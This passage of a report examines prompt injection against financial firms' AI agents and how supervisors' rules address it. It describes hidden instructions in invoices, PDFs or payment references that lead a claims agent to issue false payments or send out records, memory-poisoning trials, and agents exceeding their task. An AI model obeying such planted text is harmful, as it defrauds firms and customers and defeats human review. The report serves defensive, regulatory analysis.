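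*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the failures. In 80 of these, users had switched off approval requests or otherwise let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. Some cases fell into both groups. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how often review works.

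Human review did much better in *VerificAgent* (2025). In 60 trials, testers tried to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory. Thirteen got past two automated filters, and human reviewers removed all 13. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. The reviewers also had an easier task than a claims handler who has to find one false figure in a 40-page file that comes with a convincing summary. They read short, plain sentences, such as a rule never to ask before deleting old versions of files.

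### What a reviewer has to see

A handler who sees only "Pay £900 for vehicle repair?" and an AI-written summary is mostly approving the summary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares approval screens that differ in whether they show the details of the action, the relevant policy, earlier actions and their combined consequences. For the £900 payment, a useful screen would show:

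- the amount and account number, taken from the payment system and not from the agent's description
- the rule that sent the payment to a handler
- earlier payments on the claim, and the total if this one goes ahead
- the original invoice next to the text the model read, with any invisible text marked
- whether anyone can cancel the payment later, which *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing

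The approval also has to apply to exactly what the handler saw. The software can store the approved amount and account number, and refuse to pay if either has changed. This guards against the screen showing one action while the model performs another. The insurer can test how attentive its reviewers are by adding fake claims to their queue and counting how many they catch.

Careful review takes time. If the agent proposes 60 small payments a day and a handler needs ten minutes to compare each with its documents, the reviews take ten hours a day, and a customer who files a claim on Friday evening may wait until Monday. Twenty-second reviews would take only 20 minutes in total, but would probably catch little more than obvious mistakes. In programming, Anthropic found that business users who switched to automatic checks submitted about 25% more code changes. This gives a rough idea of how much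 approval slows work there, but those users chose to switch and may have differed from the others.

Sending fewer cases to people can save time while keeping some human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model sorted 18 actions in advance. It allowed eight and passed ten to a person, including all seven that went beyond the agent's task. An attacker might fool that model too, so the insurer would still need its fixed limits. The payment rules could handle most of the 60 claims, and a handler could spend 20 minutes on each of the ten most unusual and three picked at random. That would take a little over four hours a day.

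## What do financial supervisors expect?

Most financial supervisors expect banks and insurers to protect AI systems under the rules that already cover their other technology. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) names prompt injection and recommends testing for it, but its recommendations are voluntary. The EU's law on digital resilience is binding but doesn't mention prompt injection. Firms therefore have to work out how a general duty to manage technology risk applies to specific attacks, such as a payment reference that contains instructions for an AI system.

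| Text | Issued by | Applies to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound practices for AI | FSB | Financial firms of all kinds | Voluntary |
| "Super intelligence" framework | OCC | Examiners of US national banks | No requirements for banks |
| Model-risk guidance | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | US banks | Not enforceable |
| AI risk guidelines, proposed November 2025 | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial firms in Singapore | Not binding, but can affect how MAS rates a firm |
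| Consumer Duty, senior managers regime | UK regulators | UK financial firms | Binding |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Binding |
| Opinion on AI governance | EIOPA | National insurance supervisors in the EU | Interprets existing law |
| Model bulletin on AI | NAIC | Insurers in US states that adopt it | Rests on existing state law |

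### The FSB's menu of practices

The FSB published its twelve practices as a draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. It has no power over individual firms, and in the draft it calls the practices a "menu". The practices may still matter in an inspection. Freas and colleagues expect them to influence supervisors because the practices bring together expectations already emerging from major regulators.

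In Practice 11 of the draft, which covers cyber risk, the FSB recommends that firms give AI agents and their sub-agents only the access they need, and think through possible attacks while designing a system. It also recommends using red teams, testers who play the attacker, to try prompt injection and model inversion and check whether the controls against them work. For up-to-date lists of attacks, the FSB points to public catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and the US standards institute NIST. It wants firms to share near-misses as well as incidents, which would help fill the gap in evidence about real attacks.

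The FSB's menu doesn't rank these measures. Practice 11 lists AI-powered firewalls alongside least privilege as protection against prompt injection, although adaptive attackers have beaten many such filters. A bank could report progress on this practice by buying a firewall, even if its assistant still had access to every customer's records. The draft also sets no numerical limit on how many attacks a system may let through before a firm should keep it out of service.

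The FSB's case study for this practice covers an attack made with AI, not an attack on a firm's own AI. A British industry group added AI scenarios to its library of crisis exercises in 2026. In the one the FSB describes, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. A bank that rehearsed only this scenario would not learn how its own assistant handles a hostile payment reference. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB didn't develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, though the FSB thought some of the practices would help.

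The final version is stricter about agents than the draft. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB made the change after feedback and because more firms wanted to use agents.

The claims agent's £500 limit and its verified-account check could both serve as triggers. The draft also mentions a low confidence score from the AI as a possible trigger. This is much weaker against an attacker, because a hidden instruction that makes the agent approve a false claim may also leave its confidence score high.

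The FSB also dropped a recommendation to adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison was partly useful, since an agent does need its own identity and limited access, but the draft already recommended those separately. Other staff controls, such as the threat of dismissal, don't carry over to agents. An agent might obey a hidden order to approve an invoice, whereas a claims handler who found it would probably report it.

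### US guidance that leaves out language models

American banks have long had guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or treating customers wrongly because a model is flawed or misused. A central idea is "effective challenge", which means that qualified people who didn't build the model look for its weaknesses. The three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version asks for practices that suit a bank's size and how it uses models, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

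Generative and agentic AI fall outside its scope (Quartz, 2026). The regulators plan to ask separately for information about how banks use these systems. The scope therefore includes a conventional model that scores card payments for fraud but not the assistant that reads payment references, although strangers can influence both.

According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the regulators also withdrew the main 2011 guidance, a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. A bank that had extended the 2011 guidance to its chatbot can no longer cite it as current.

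An opinion article in American Banker argues that this lets banks choose their own approach but still requires them to have one. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, because they can ask about anything that affects its safety and soundness. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance had in effect been a rule. The new guidance might likewise be more binding than the word "guidance" suggests. That comparison is less convincing now that the regulators have promised not to criticise banks for ignoring the new guidance, but the point about examiners' questions doesn't depend on the comparison.

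### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's framework of 4 November gives examiners a set of such questions and briefly mentions customers' outside agents. Its term for AI, "super intelligence", follows a September executive order, and the OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, according to Morrison Foerster. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

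Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks needn't set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. This has a practical advantage for security. If an assistant can make payments, the people who already oversee payment fraud should be responsible for it, rather than an AI committee that may know little about payments. The disadvantage is that every department could miss a prompt injection, because the payment instruction and the network connection may each look valid to the team that checks it.

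The OCC suggests that banks may rank their uses of AI by the possible consequences, how much authority they give the system and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. On this basis, a simple chatbot that can issue refunds would rank above an advanced model that only drafts memos for an analyst.

The framework has sixteen components, including testing, third-party risk and documentation. The cybersecurity section is less than a page long, according to the contents list published by the OCC (2026). Another component extends model risk management to AI, which fits poorly with the April guidance. Examiners have a supplement for generative AI, but the guidance it would supplement excludes generative AI.

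The framework could still change what banks do, even though they have no duty to use it. If it prompts an examiner to ask for the results of injection tests, the bank will usually answer. But two examiners could accept very different answers, because the OCC has set no common standard.

### Singapore's guidelines and Britain's existing duties

Singapore's central bank, MAS, has gone further towards AI-specific guidance. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines under which firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate the risk of each and apply controls from design to retirement, including testing, human oversight, cyber security and the management of later changes. The guidelines would cover generative AI and agents, and firms would have twelve months to comply. The proposal is separate from SAFR, the voluntary checkpoint for agents' actions.

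MAS guidelines aren't law, but they have more force than the FSB's list of options because how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's overall assessment of it. The parts on inventories and later changes are particularly relevant to attacks, because vendors can add AI features or replace models without notice. MAS lets firms decide how much testing is enough, so an insurer could test its agent only against a fixed list of old attacks and consider that sufficient.

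The UK has chosen to rely on existing duties rather than new rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has made no new AI rules and that its existing ones apply. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports this approach and argues that the main difficulty is applying the available guidance in practice. Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that published relevant material within 18 months, which may be part of that difficulty.

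Two of those existing regimes have real force. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for particular parts of the business. Neither was written with prompt injection in mind, but researchers have published working demonstrations, so a bank would now struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a hostile payment reference. If the bank had given its assistant wide access without testing it, the FCA could ask the responsible executive to explain the decision.

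The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to consider how it should respond to AI in retail finance, leaves both regimes unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regimes apply to autonomous AI. That would help in cases such as a web page hijacking a customer's AI agent, where it is unclear how much harm the bank should have prevented.

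In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision and from firms that test AI with its help. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), updated on 1 December, can help firms understand which practices the regulator favours, but it creates no new duties. UK authorities issued two other texts in May and November 2026, which deal mainly with attacks carried out using AI. Their advice is useful against criminals who use AI to find software flaws faster, but less useful to a bank whose AI assistant has misread a customer's transactions.

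### DORA and the problem of authorised access

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. These requirements cover AI assistants because they are technology systems, although the law does not mention prompt injection.

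The reporting rules show how a general law can leave gaps for AI systems. An incident that affects a critical service usually counts as major if it crosses two of several thresholds, such as costs above €100,000 or an effect on more than 10% of the service's customers. It also counts as major if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses. But an attacker who uses prompt injection may never gain unauthorised access, because the AI assistant acts through its own authorised access.

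Suppose an injection makes an EU insurer's claims agent issue 40 false payments of €500 each. The total of €20,000 is well below the cost threshold and few customers are affected, so the insurer may not have to report the attack, even though the same hidden text could work on every insurer that uses the same agent. The thresholds keep supervisors from receiving too many reports of minor faults, but they also make official incident counts a poor measure of how often small injections succeed.

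DORA also requires the firms that supervisors select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. Such a test could include an attack on an AI agent, but the FSB thinks more work is needed on the ethical, legal and practical questions before AI scenarios are added. One risk is that a test injection could spread through a live assistant and reach real customers.

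DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities directly supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical, including by inspecting them and issuing recommendations. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors may therefore be able to inspect the data centre where a bank's model runs but not the company that trained the model, unless one company does both.

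The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury decides which suppliers fall under it, and the financial regulators set standards for the services those suppliers provide to the industry. Both regimes focus on whether a supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once. They are less suited to a model that keeps running but has become easier to manipulate, because there is no outage to report.

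### What insurance supervisors ask for

Insurance supervisors have written more about unfair decisions by AI systems than about attacks on them. Their concern about fairness is reasonable because insurers can use AI to set prices and reject claims. But a system that treats every honest customer fairly can still follow instructions hidden in a garage's invoice.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for the industry, published an application paper on AI in 2025. The paper explains how existing principles apply to AI and has a section on robustness, safety and security, but creates no new requirements. In its draft practices, the FSB also cites a 2026 IAIS text on using crisis scenarios to keep insurers operating. An insurer could use such a scenario to work out how it would handle claims if it had to switch off a manipulated AI agent for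 a week.

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion is more directly useful to European insurers. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law and DORA. It covers data quality, record keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, with measures proportionate to each system's risk. It mainly concerns AI systems outside the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act classifies AI used for credit scoring or for pricing individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk. Its requirements for those systems include protection against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model fail, which makes it one of the few laws to name attacks on AI. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these requirements. An insurer's agent that handles motor claims isn't on the high-risk list, even if it makes payments by itself, because the list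 reflects possible harm to people's rights more than exposure to fraud. For that agent, the insurer would have to rely on EIOPA's opinion and DORA instead.

In the US, state regulators supervise insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. About half of the states had issued a version of it by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers need a written programme for governing AI, and regulators can ask to see it and the insurer's contracts with AI vendors. The bulletin mentions vulnerable data as a risk but concentrates on inaccurate or unfairly discriminatory decisions.

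The NAIC's older model law on data security, from 2017, may fit prompt injection better. It defines a cybersecurity event to include "misuse" of an information system as well as unauthorised access to it. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions and emails out medical records has plausibly been misused, regardless of whose login it was using, so the law could cover an attack that a more precise reporting rule in DORA might miss. In states that have adopted the law, an insurer may have to notify the regulator of a serious case within 72 hours.

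### Existing rules or rules for AI?

The best argument for relying on existing rules is that the most dependable defences aren't specific to AI. Payment limits, approval by a second person and narrow access all existed before LLMs, and supervisors already know how to inspect them. A bank that lets any program change a customer's account number without a check has a weakness, whether or not the program uses an AI model. General rules also stay useful for longer than lists of attacks. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) made this kind of argument to the FSB, asking it to keep the practices principles-based and technology-neutral. GFMA has an interest in the outcome because its members would have to follow any stricter rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

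However, some existing rules rely on assumptions that AI systems break. Reporting rules may depend on unauthorised access, which a prompt injection may not involve. Tests rely on a system's behaviour staying the same, but a supplier can replace the model overnight. A small insurer may not realise that its duty to protect its systems covers instructions hidden in white text in a PDF. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, found it unclear how existing principles apply to AI agents in several areas, particularly liability.

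The disagreement is partly about how much firms can work out without help. A large bank with its own red team can work out from a general duty that it should test its payment references, while a small bank that buys a finished assistant might never ask the vendor about them. In a discussion paper that isn't official policy, the Dubai Financial Services Authority considers existing frameworks for cybersecurity and suppliers still relevant, but discusses the authority of AI agents separately.

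AI-specific guidance seems most useful where it specifies what evidence a firm should produce under the general rules. A supervisor could ask an insurer to keep the exact text its AI agent read before each payment, and to repeat its prompt injection tests whenever the vendor changes the model. These requests don't prescribe a particular defence, so they wouldn't become outdated when a better one appeared.

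Reporting is harder to leave to voluntary guidance, because competitors get most of the benefit when a firm reports a successful prompt injection. To learn how common these attacks are, supervisors will probably have to set a shared definition of prompt injection and require firms to report attacks even when the loss is small.
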